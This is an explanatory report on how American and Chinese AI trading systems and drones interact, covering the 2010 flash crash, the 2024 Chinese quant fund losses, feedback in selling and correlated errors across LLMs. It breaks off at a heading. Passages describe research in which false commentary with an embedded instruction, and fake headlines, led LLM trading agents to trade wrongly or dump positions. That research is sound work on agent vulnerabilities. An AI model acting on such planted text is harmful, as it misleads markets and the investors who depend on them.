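# American and Chinese AI systems in financial markets and airspace: how they interact and what keeps them stable

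## Where American and Chinese automated systems meet

Automated systems built in the United States and China trade in some of the same financial markets and fly in some of the same airspace. The trading systems range from simple programs that split a large order into small ones to agents that read the news and choose what to buy. The aircraft include hobby drones, survey aircraft and military reconnaissance drones. Many of these systems react faster than a person can intervene, and no single regulator or air traffic authority supervises both countries' systems.

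Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, warns about AI in both fields in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), a Project Syndicate essay that the Australian institute Asialink republished in January. He writes that AI-powered trading "could cause a market crash in the absence of adequate firewalling". He also expects a growing risk that the two militaries' systems will accidentally trigger a conflict or an escalation as both use more AI and take less time to decide. Sullivan gives each warning one sentence and does not describe how the crash would happen or what a firewall between trading systems would consist of. His sentence on trading names neither country, and American programs could cause such a crash with no Chinese program involved.

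The military concern has also been raised in China. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a false warning or a misclassification by an AI system could look like a deliberate attack to the other government, which would have little time or information to tell the difference. In September 2026, the month the essay appeared, the two governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel.

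### Programs, agents and aircraft

An automated trading program is software that generates or sends orders to buy and sell without a person approving each one. The drafting note to China's trading rules, the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *《证券市场程序化交易管理规定（试行）》起草说明* (2024), uses nearly the same definition, covering programs that automatically generate *or* issue trading instructions. The definition therefore also applies when a manager picks shares personally and leaves the execution to software, as the lawyer Melody Yang points out in *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* (2026). "Quant" funds, which choose their trades with statistical models, are the best-known users of such programs.

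Most exchanges match orders in an order book, a list of offers to buy and to sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell a share are 500 at $10.00 and 500 at $10.01. A program that buys 800 at once takes the whole first offer and 300 from the second. This raises the price for the next program that buys to $10.01, though neither program has any information about the other. If 50,000 shares had been on offer at $10.00, the same order would not have changed the price. Traders use the word liquidity for how much one can buy or sell without moving the price much.

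An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read information and decide on trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores past experience, reasons about what to do, executes the trade and adjusts to the outcome. Of the 185 studies in the survey, 80 let a system issue trades and then scored those trades against past, simulated or live prices. Past prices do not respond to new orders, so a test that uses them cannot show how the agent would affect others in the market.

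A pilot on the ground or on a ship flies a remotely piloted aircraft over a radio link. In an autonomous aircraft, software makes the flight decisions without a pilot's intervention. Many drones switch between the two modes, for example when the radio link drops. Separation is the minimum distance aircraft must keep from one another. Between airliners at cruising height, it is usually 1,000 feet vertically or, under radar control, about five nautical miles horizontally.

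A fail-safe is a mechanism that brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, meaning a condition in which the system can stay without causing further harm. Markets and airspace are useful to compare because an exchange can usually pause trading while people work out what happened, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight and wait. Pausing trading may cost investors money. A jet has to keep moving to stay up, and a hovering drone is running down its battery, so an aircraft's fail-safe has to keep it flying while dealing with the fault.

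### Three ways one system can affect another

Automated systems affect each other directly when they trade in the same order book or fly in the same airspace. American and Chinese models shared an order book in a small experiment in October 2025. The research firm Nof1 gave six leading LLMs, four American and two Chinese, $10,000 each to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid "with zero human intervention" (Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*). After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen had gained 22.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 62%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. DeepSeek, the other Chinese model, also made money, and all the American models lost money.

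News reports treated this as a national contest, though Nof1 cautioned that the early results might be luck, Asianet Newsable reported. The set-up matters more here than the ranking, because models from both countries sent orders to the same exchange with real money and no person in between. The total stake was $60,000, far too little to show whether one model's trades disturbed another's. One firm also ran all six models, so the test brought together Chinese-built and American-built software but not Chinese and American traders.

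Programs that trade on different exchanges can also affect each other through linked prices. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and investors can convert one American share into eight Hong Kong shares, or the reverse. Suppose automated selling in New York pushes the American price down 5% while Hong Kong's market is closed. When it opens, a program there that compares the two prices may sell until the gap closes. The two exchanges' regular sessions don't overlap, so the first program can affect the second even if they never run at the same time. Aviation has no close equivalent, because nothing like a shared price links aircraft a thousand miles apart.

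American and Chinese systems can also move together through a common cause, when both respond to the same event without affecting each other. On 23 March 2026 the Shanghai Composite Index fell 3.6% in a fourth week of escalating Middle East tensions, while markets elsewhere were also falling. In *Did Quant Funds Amplify China's Market Rout?* (2026), Caixin asked whether the country's quant funds had worsened the fall or only followed it. Someone looking only at price charts could easily mistake such a day for contagion between American and Chinese programs, when the same news would explain falls in both countries.

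Training data can also be a common cause of failure in American and Chinese systems, because developers in both countries train LLMs on much of the same public text. Satellite navigation can be another. The American GPS and the Chinese BeiDou both broadcast a civil signal centred on 1575.42 megahertz, so a jammer on that frequency can deprive an American drone and a Chinese-made one of their position at the same moment, even if each carries receivers for both systems.

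AI models can react differently to the same input. Starting in April 2026, HKU Business School in Hong Kong gave ten American and Chinese models the same live market data, tools and starting capital of $100,000, mainly to trade currencies. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that six weeks later Qwen was up 9.9% and DeepSeek was down 15.1%, and that the number of trades ranged from about 200 for one model to more than 1,000 for others. It is unclear from the school's account whether the orders reached a real market. If they did not, the models shared a data feed but could not have affected one another. Returns this far apart make it hard to argue that LLM agents always trade alike, but they do not rule out the agents all selling on one very bad day, which is the case that matters for a crash.

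### How much contact there is

Foreign quant firms are among the main automated traders of mainland Chinese shares, alongside domestic private funds and brokers trading for themselves, according to a committee of China's fund industry association (Du (2026), in *科技股大跌是因为“量化砸盘”？*). ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026) names two American firms, Two Sigma and D. E. Shaw, among the few global managers to have made quantitative strategies work in China.

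Foreign firms need a permitted route to trade Chinese shares, and Yang describes three. A firm can obtain a licence as a qualified foreign investor. It can send orders through Stock Connect, the link between the Hong Kong exchange and those in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Or it can sign a swap, a contract under which a broker pays the firm any gains on a set of Chinese shares and collects any losses from it. Since 12 January 2026, investors who run programs through Stock Connect have had to report their capital, borrowing, strategy and software. Swaps are less visible. Yang wrote in May that regulators did not yet require full disclosure of the trades beneath them, though new derivatives rules due in November might change that. *Quantitative Trading Fact and Fiction* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) explains that the exchanges have also slowed both foreign and domestic programs by having brokers move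 clients' servers out of the exchanges' data centres.

Official figures provide a rough upper limit on American programs' share of Shanghai trading through one of these routes, Stock Connect. Between 27 April and 8 May 2026, investors traded about 8.8 trillion yuan of shares in Shanghai, and orders through Stock Connect came to 1.14 trillion (Shanghai Stock Exchange's *沪市市场运行情况例行发布* (2026)). That is 13% of turnover, or about half as much if the Stock Connect figure counts both purchases and sales while the exchange's total counts each trade once. The Stock Connect figure includes human investors and every nationality, so American programs must account for less. Foreign investors held a record of more than 4 trillion yuan ($588 billion) of mainland shares in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Foreign investors' holdings of Chinese A-shares hit record high in first half* (2026).

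China's capital controls are the main limit on mainland investors trading abroad. Mainland institutions need an official quota to invest abroad, and individuals can ordinarily convert only $50,000 worth of yuan a year. Hong Kong has no such controls, which makes it the main regulated market where American and mainland money trade side by side. Cryptocurrency exchanges are even more open. Beijing bans cryptocurrency trading on the mainland, but people elsewhere can still run a Chinese model on Hyperliquid, as Nof1 did.

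How much of this trading is automated depends on what one counts:

- **Mainland China.** The commentator Guo Shiliang puts quant trading at about 30% of daily share turnover (Guo (2026), in *量化私募上半年增长超万亿元，A股散户投资者如何战胜量化？*). The economist Ren Zeping, a critic of the funds, says 30% to 40%, and more than half in small companies' shares (JRJ's *任泽平：量化交易泛滥既无法支持新质生产力发展* (2026)).
- **United States.** Guo's figure is about 80%, with no source given. High-frequency trading alone, the fastest kind, made up just over half of share volume according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, an undated article whose number may be old. In a 2026 report that covers North America, the research firm Coalition Greenwich found that fund managers' trading desks send nearly 40% of their orders through algorithms.

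The American figures are compatible because the last covers only fund managers, not the trading firms that run almost entirely on software. None of the figures separates LLM trading agents from older programs. Programs probably handle most share trading in the United States and a large minority in mainland China. A more precise estimate would need data that the exchanges hold.

Contact in the air is more limited, because each country controls its own airspace and doesn't let the other's drones roam there. But DJI of Shenzhen has long supplied most of the small drones that Americans fly, so drones running Chinese-designed flight software operate close to American aircraft every day, flown by American pilots under American rules. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have bought Chinese armed drones, and the US military flies its own in the same region. The American and Chinese armed forces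 meet mainly in the western Pacific, where both fly crewed aircraft and drones through international airspace.

### What has happened and what people fear

No documented market crash or aircraft collision has involved American and Chinese AI systems acting on one another. The nearest recorded events are the American flash crash of May 2010 and the collision of a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001. Trading programs deepened the flash crash, a steep fall in prices that largely reversed within minutes, but Chinese systems played no known part in it. People were flying both planes in the Hainan collision, which killed the Chinese pilot.

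Even within one country, it is hard to establish what trading programs did when the market fell. When Chinese shares fell in July 2026, many investors blamed the quant funds, and Ren argued that funds with similar models all sell at once and drain the market of liquidity. The industry committee answered that several large funds had been net buyers in some of the weakest sessions (Wu (2026), in *Quant funds blamed for China’s market decline. Data suggests they softened fall*). According to Du, the committee learned this by asking leading brokers and the funds themselves, who have an interest in the answer. A fund can also finish the day as a net buyer after selling heavily for ten minutes, which is long enough for a flash crash. Ren explains how the funds could worsen a fall but provides no trading records. The securities regulator did accept in a 2024 note that strategies sometimes converge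 and add to volatility.

Most of the evidence about LLM agents comes from experiments and simulations. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave seven LLMs 64 invented market scenarios and found that more capable pairs of models traded more alike, after removing the part of each trade that corrected a wrong price. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) fed measured LLM decisions into a simulated market to find how many similarly behaving agents it takes to cause a crash. Live evidence is starting to appear. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured real-time trading calls and found that the models' shared errors leaned towards expecting prices to rise, though this finding concerns forecasts and is far from evidence of a crash.

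Sullivan and Xiao give reasons to expect that a fault could spread from one country to the other or that a government could misread it, but neither cites a case in which an American and a Chinese system triggered each other.

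## How trading programs turn a price fall into a flash crash

When falling prices make trading programs sell, their sales push prices lower and can set off more selling. The best-documented case is the American flash crash of 6 May 2010. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on it that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the report's summary, which gives the times of the main events almost to the second.

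### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that afternoon, largely because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

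At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute was 900. If volume then doubled, so did the target, even if the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale this large before, it used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

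High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The mutual fund's program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster, and the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold shares to offset them, which pushed down share prices too.

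By 2:45:13 the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with one another. Over the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staffs compared this to a game of hot potato. The remaining buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to keep stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, from triggering one another. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

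The mutual fund's program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while the price rose. Heavy selling alone therefore can't explain the crash, and the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Market makers, firms that regularly offer both to buy and to sell, had programs that paused automatically after a large price move. Their staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. Pausing protected each firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else, and a significant number of firms withdrew completely.

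The only bids left for some sell orders were then "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent that market makers post to meet a duty to quote. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) repeats the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel them. The main indexes ended the day down about 3%.

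### The dispute over causes

In a separate study, also called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used CME records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. They classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. As a group, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so the two groups were unlikely to absorb an order for 75,000. The high-frequency traders also bought and sold in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before it, so nothing suggests that their programs malfunctioned.

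In a 2014 draft of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last buy orders at each price before slower traders could reach them. This broadly matches the joint report, but the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same research, so the two are not independent.

A common objection is that the mutual fund's order was too small to cause such a fall. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used the market's usual volume and volatility to estimate that selling 75,000 contracts would lower the price by 0.61%. The actual fall was 5.12%. They suggest that speed may explain the difference, because the fund sold about fifteen times faster than sellers in similar cases. If the temporary part of the price impact rises in proportion to speed, the predicted fall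 is larger than the actual one. They describe this part of their discussion as speculative.

Eric Hunsader of the data firm Nanex went further and called the order a red herring, according to Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring*. Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have driven the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

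Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation involves firms that compare prices across markets. These firms normally buy where a large seller is active and resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in other markets. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices in different markets drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash. Menkveld takes this as a sign that the link had weakened and left the seller with only local buyers. This fits the joint report because it could explain why an order the market might otherwise have absorbed did so much damage.

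The US government later identified another possible contributor, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. He admitted to spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how his program kept roughly $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini's book on 6 May, 20% to 29% of all the sell orders there. The program changed these orders more than 81,000 times to keep them a few price steps from the current price. A court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book and ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020).

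Sarao's admission doesn't show that he caused the crash, and the timing of his orders and the size of their effect both suggest that he didn't. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016), the average price drop while his program was running, over several years, was just over one tick, the smallest price step in the E-mini and then about 0.02% of the price. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full order book and found little or no relationship between imbalances as far from the best price as his orders were and later price movements. They judged it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash.

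Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the CME's five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label those trades as delayed, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The labelling began shortly after the pause, so either event might have brought buyers back. They call the finding preliminary.

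The mutual fund's order is still the most likely trigger, but probably only because it arrived quickly in a market that had already lost more than half of its waiting buy orders.

### How selling feeds on itself

The feedback gain, written *a*, is the further price fall that programs cause by reacting to a fall of one unit. Suppose bad news takes 1% off a price and *a* is 0.6. The programs' first round of selling takes off another 0.6%. They react to that fall too, which takes off 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36%, then 0.216%, and so on. An initial shock *s* therefore ends as:

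*s* + *as* + *a*²*s* + *a*³*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *a*)

The formula holds when *a* is at least 0 and less than 1. With *a* = 0.6, the 1% shock becomes 1%/0.4, or 2.5%. The total rises slowly at first and then very fast:

| Feedback gain (*a*) | Total fall after a 1% shock |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 or more | no limit within the model |

When *a* = 1, each round of selling is as large as the one before, and when *a* is above 1, each round is larger, so in the model the fall never stops. In a real market, it eventually stops because a circuit breaker halts trading, the sellers run out of things to sell, or new buyers notice that prices are far too low.

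*a* is the amount programs sell for each 1% fall multiplied by how far each dollar of selling moves the price. Suppose programs sell $600 million of shares for each 1% fall, and it takes $1 billion of selling to move the price by 1%. Then *a* is 0.6. If half the buyers leave, so that $500 million is enough to move the price by 1%, *a* rises to 1.2. The programs haven't changed, but an initial 1% fall that would have stopped at 2.5% now has no limit.

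This is why thin liquidity is dangerous. Market makers that stop quoting have the same effect, and they often stop because the price is falling, so *a* can rise during a crash. The formula keeps *a* fixed, so it would understate the fall when that happens.

Stop-loss orders and margin calls raise *a* by increasing the amount sold. A margin call is a lender's demand for more money when assets bought with a loan lose value. Suppose a fund invests $100 million of its own money and $300 million of borrowed money in shares. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $360 million, and only $60 million of that is the fund's own money after subtracting the loan. A lender that allows at most $4 of shares for each $1 of the fund's money would now allow only $240 million. Unless the fund can find more cash, it has to sell $120 million of shares, a third of what it holds.

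Real markets may have come close to *a* = 1. Leveraged exchange-traded funds promise a multiple of an index's daily return, so they have to buy when the market rises and sell when it falls. Kyle and Obizhaeva cite an estimate by the economist Tugkan Tuzun that in 2008 and 2009, a 1% fall in financial companies' shares would have made these funds sell about $1 billion, enough to push prices down by roughly another 1%.

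We can't work out *a* from the 2010 crash alone, because a single crash doesn't provide enough information to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the speed of the selling. As an illustration, if the mutual fund's order was a shock of 0.61% and feedback caused the rest of the 5.12% fall, *a* would be about 0.88. But the speed of the selling could account for the whole fall with no feedback at all.

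### The Chinese quant funds of February 2024

Selling can also trigger more selling over days, as it did in China in early 2024. Many quant funds had bought similar small-company shares, which had surged in 2023 while large companies' shares fell. Fortune (2024) reported that when the small-company shares began to slump, some investors asked for their money back and the funds cut their holdings. Li Minghong, who manages a fund that invests in hedge funds, called the episode China's first liquidity crisis caused by a stampede out of crowded quant strategies.

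Borrowing made the problem worse. Many funds used direct market access (DMA) swaps, contracts with brokers that let them hold more shares than their own money would buy. They typically also bet against an index, so that if the whole market moved, gains on one side would offset losses on the other. In February the government had state-backed funds buy shares to prop up the main indexes. Risk.net's *How China's equities intervention caused a quant fund quake* describes how this steadied the market but made the quant funds' trade fail. Large companies' shares held up the index while small companies' shares fell, so a fund could lose on both sides at once.

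The losses were heavy, though estimates cover different funds and periods:

- **January.** Private quant funds lost 7.2% on average, compared with a 6.3% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies, according to Bloomberg's *Quant Hedge Funds Suffered Rare Losses in China's Stock Meltdown* (2024).
- **Early February.** Many quant products lost more than 15% in a week, according to Qatar Tribune's *Chinese hedge funds struggle to calm investors amid losses*.
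- **First half of the year.** The average loss was 8.6%, and 14% for funds tracking the CSI 1000 index of smaller companies, The Express Tribune reported.

The crisis was largely confined to the small companies that the funds had crowded into, and the broader market did much better. MSCI's *Micro-Cap Crowding and Liquidity Crunch in China Quant Funds* (2024) notes that the index provider's main measure of mainland shares was up 1.2% for the year by 23 February.

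The authorities responded within weeks. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred Lingjun Investment, one of the biggest quant firms, from trading for three days for breaking rules on orderly trading. On 28 February the China Securities Regulatory Commission promised to supervise DMA swaps more closely and to guide the industry in controlling their size and the borrowing behind them (Yue, 2024, *Why Can't Quantitative Private Equity Escape the Vicious Circle of Leverage*). Regulators had already been giving firms private guidance. They had not ordered funds to cut existing positions, but the guidance raised fears of more selling, according to Bloomberg (2024). An index of small companies fell 6.8% on 28 February, after eight days of gains.

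This was a crowded exit rather than a flash crash. In the flash crash, prices recovered within minutes once buyers returned, and the mutual fund could easily have waited. The Chinese funds had less choice, because their investors wanted money back and their borrowing left little room for losses. A five-second pause would not have helped them. Each round of selling took hours or days, so people had time to intervene, but intervening could also do harm. Bloomberg's *Man Group Says China Stock Rout Mirrors 2007 US Quant Meltdown* reports that a portfolio manager at the hedge fund company Man Group believed the government's intervention compounded the funds' losses.

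### What LLM trading agents change

LLM trading agents can read news and reason about it, but they act more slowly than the programs that dominated the 2010 crash. An agent that needed five seconds per decision could have made only two or three decisions while high-frequency traders exchanged those 27,000 contracts. It could more easily do what the mutual fund did, which was to decide to sell a large holding and pass the order to a fast program with a badly chosen rule. Slowness would matter even less in a crowded exit. AI models may already have contributed to the Chinese one. Republic World (2024) reported that Liangdao Fund, a quant firm, acknowledged that AI-driven models had worsened the boom and bust in small companies' shares. These were probably statistical models for picking shares, not LLM agents.

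An agent that can read the news could calm a market or unsettle it. In 2010 some firms stayed out of the market because they feared a disaster they hadn't heard about. An agent that checked the news, found nothing and bought shares would have lowered *a*. But an agent could also treat headlines about the fall as fresh bad news and sell. False reports could mislead it too. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American share prices dropped about 1% within minutes before recovering.

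Research from 2025 and 2026 provides little direct evidence of how LLM agents would behave in a crash. Xia and colleagues list delay and market impact among the field's unsolved problems. They examined tests of 80 trading systems and found a stated allowance for trading costs in only 47. A test without this allowance can make frequent trading look more profitable than it would be. Tests on past prices also can't be used to estimate *a*, because those prices can't react to an agent's orders.

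The simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* comes closer, because its agents' trades can cause a crash. But its results depend on how the simulated buyers behave when prices fall, and in 2010 most real buyers withdrew within 15 minutes.

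## Why models from rival developers can make the same mistake

If one trading agent sells a share for no good reason, other traders can buy it and the mistake hardly matters. But few buyers remain if most agents make the same mistake at the same moment. This would be a correlated failure, in which several systems fail at the same time because of something they share, such as data, design or a supplier. Using models from rival companies or countries protects against this only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

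### The risk floor

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross, Eric So, Zoe De Simone, Charles Pozniak and Andrew Lo, of MIT and Harvard, calculate how much the errors of many agents cancel out. They split each agent's trade into a part that corrects the price and a remainder. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. The part of an agent's trade that depends on the $20 gap pushes the price towards $120. The remainder comes from everything else that influenced the trade, such as a recent trend, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash.

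Let *σ*² be the variance of one agent's remainder, which measures how widely it spreads around its average. Let *ρ* be the average correlation between two agents' remainders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. The variance of the average remainder of *N* agents is then:

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

As *N* grows, (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* shrinks towards zero, but *ρσ*² stays the same. This constant term is the risk floor, the part of a group's error that remains however many members it has. Adding agents can bring the error close to zero if *ρ* is 0, but doesn't reduce it at all if *ρ* is 1.

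To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They measured a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, so *ρ* is about 0.48. Dividing *σ*² by the group's variance shows how many independent models would do equally well:

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.48, ten models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above 1/0.48, or about 2.1.

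The true figure for a market may be less worrying. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's answers over five tries, which probably raised *ρ* by removing some of the random variation that separate agents would have when trading. The remainder also isn't always a mistake, because an agent can have a sensible reason to react to a trend or an analyst.

The study found that more capable models trade more alike. It compared the 21 possible pairs of seven models, using a regression to test whether capability and a shared developer predicted how strongly each pair was correlated. Together, these two factors explained 47.5% of the variation when capability was measured by ratings from people comparing chatbots' answers, and 58.0% when it was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In both versions, only capability was a significant predictor. But each model appears in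 six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could sway the result, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect of sharing a developer.

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), did find that models from the same company share more errors. It examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. A shared company added about 2 percentage points to this rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5. On the other leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points and the same increase in accuracy added 5. These results support the link between accuracy and shared errors,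 but not the claim that a shared developer makes no difference.

Models' errors in forecasting events are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. According to earlier research it cites, the correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The human figure is a useful comparison because some correlation is unavoidable when an event surprises everyone.

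GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are all American, as are all the models that Ross and colleagues tested. Their appendix lists eight models, one more than the seven in their text, from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their risk floor therefore shows that American rivals can share errors, but it is not direct evidence about whether American and Chinese models do.

### How the same behaviour can steady or distort prices

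Ross and colleagues then put LLM traders into a simulated market for a single stock. The stock's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through the simulation and fell to $90 after two thirds. The other participants were a market maker and noise traders, which are programs that buy and sell at random. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

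With sound information, the tracking error fell steadily as LLMs replaced noise traders. The LLMs' similar behavior helped in this market because they were all correct. When all the traders were LLMs, the error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three by both measures, but it traded most cautiously and so closed the gap more slowly.

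The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent that believes the commentary puts the value at roughly $92 to $96, so it sells a share it should buy. With only LLM traders in the market, the tracking error reached five to seven times that of the noise traders alone. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. When the comments were ordinary and mixed, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

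This was a harsh test, since real commentary is rarely unanimous. The comments also included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured obedience. Ross and colleagues ran each setting only three or five times. Each simulation used only one Claude or Gemini model, so it shows what could happen if a single model dominated a market, but not what happens when rivals' models trade together.

Their mathematics suggests that mixing models can dilute errors that come from one family's design and training, but not errors that come from the agents' surroundings, such as a news feed they all read or a cash limit they all reach at once. An American and a Chinese model that read the same false report would still be exposed to the same error.

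### American and Chinese models tested together

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of mixing different models. A prediction market lets traders buy contracts that pay out if a given answer is correct. The study compared small models from Meta in the United States, Alibaba and Zhipu in China, and Mistral in France. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. Ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and mixing Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen raised this to about 2.3.

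Adding a Chinese model helped, but ten agents from two countries were still equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The test may exaggerate the problem, because its questions were about common misconceptions, which all the models could have learned from human writing, and because the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems.

*Unanimously Bullish*, by Zhang Qiyu, tracked daily calls on 24 large US-listed shares by Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek in live markets between February and November 2026. When all three made a Buy or Sell call on the same share, they unanimously chose Buy 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy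 would have achieved 64.9%.

The 0.96 correlation is less striking than it looks. Three models that all choose Buy must be right or wrong together, so the figure mostly reflects how often they all chose Buy. It also leaves out every case in which a model recommended holding, including those in which another model disagreed and chose Sell. DeepSeek made 205 Sell calls, or 27.5% of its calls, against 1.8% for Claude. Nearly all the cases in which all three models chose Buy or Sell were unanimous Buys, so they can include hardly any of DeepSeek's Sells. Most of those Sells must have come when Claude or Gemini recommended holding or made no call.

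The effect of a shared error also depends on its direction. An agent that buys after a fall lowers the feedback gain, at least while it still has cash, so this bias would have cushioned a crash at first. It would become dangerous later if the agents had all built up the same holdings and then had to sell them, as the Chinese quant funds did in 2024.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all sold their entire position after reading one fake headline. They did the same after reading the hoax press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of Emulex, an American company, in 16 minutes in 2000. In the study's simulated market, a single fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. This is the clearest evidence that American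 and Chinese models can make the same costly mistake at the same time. But people also fell for the Emulex hoax, so the models may share this weakness with human traders as much as with one another.

Models differ more in how they respond to weaker false signals. When *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave American and Chinese models fake analyst ratings, the models followed them at rates from 10% to 60%, averaging about 30%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that models agree most when the news is dramatic. If so, tests on ordinary days would understate how similarly the models behave in a crisis.

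### Shared training and distillation

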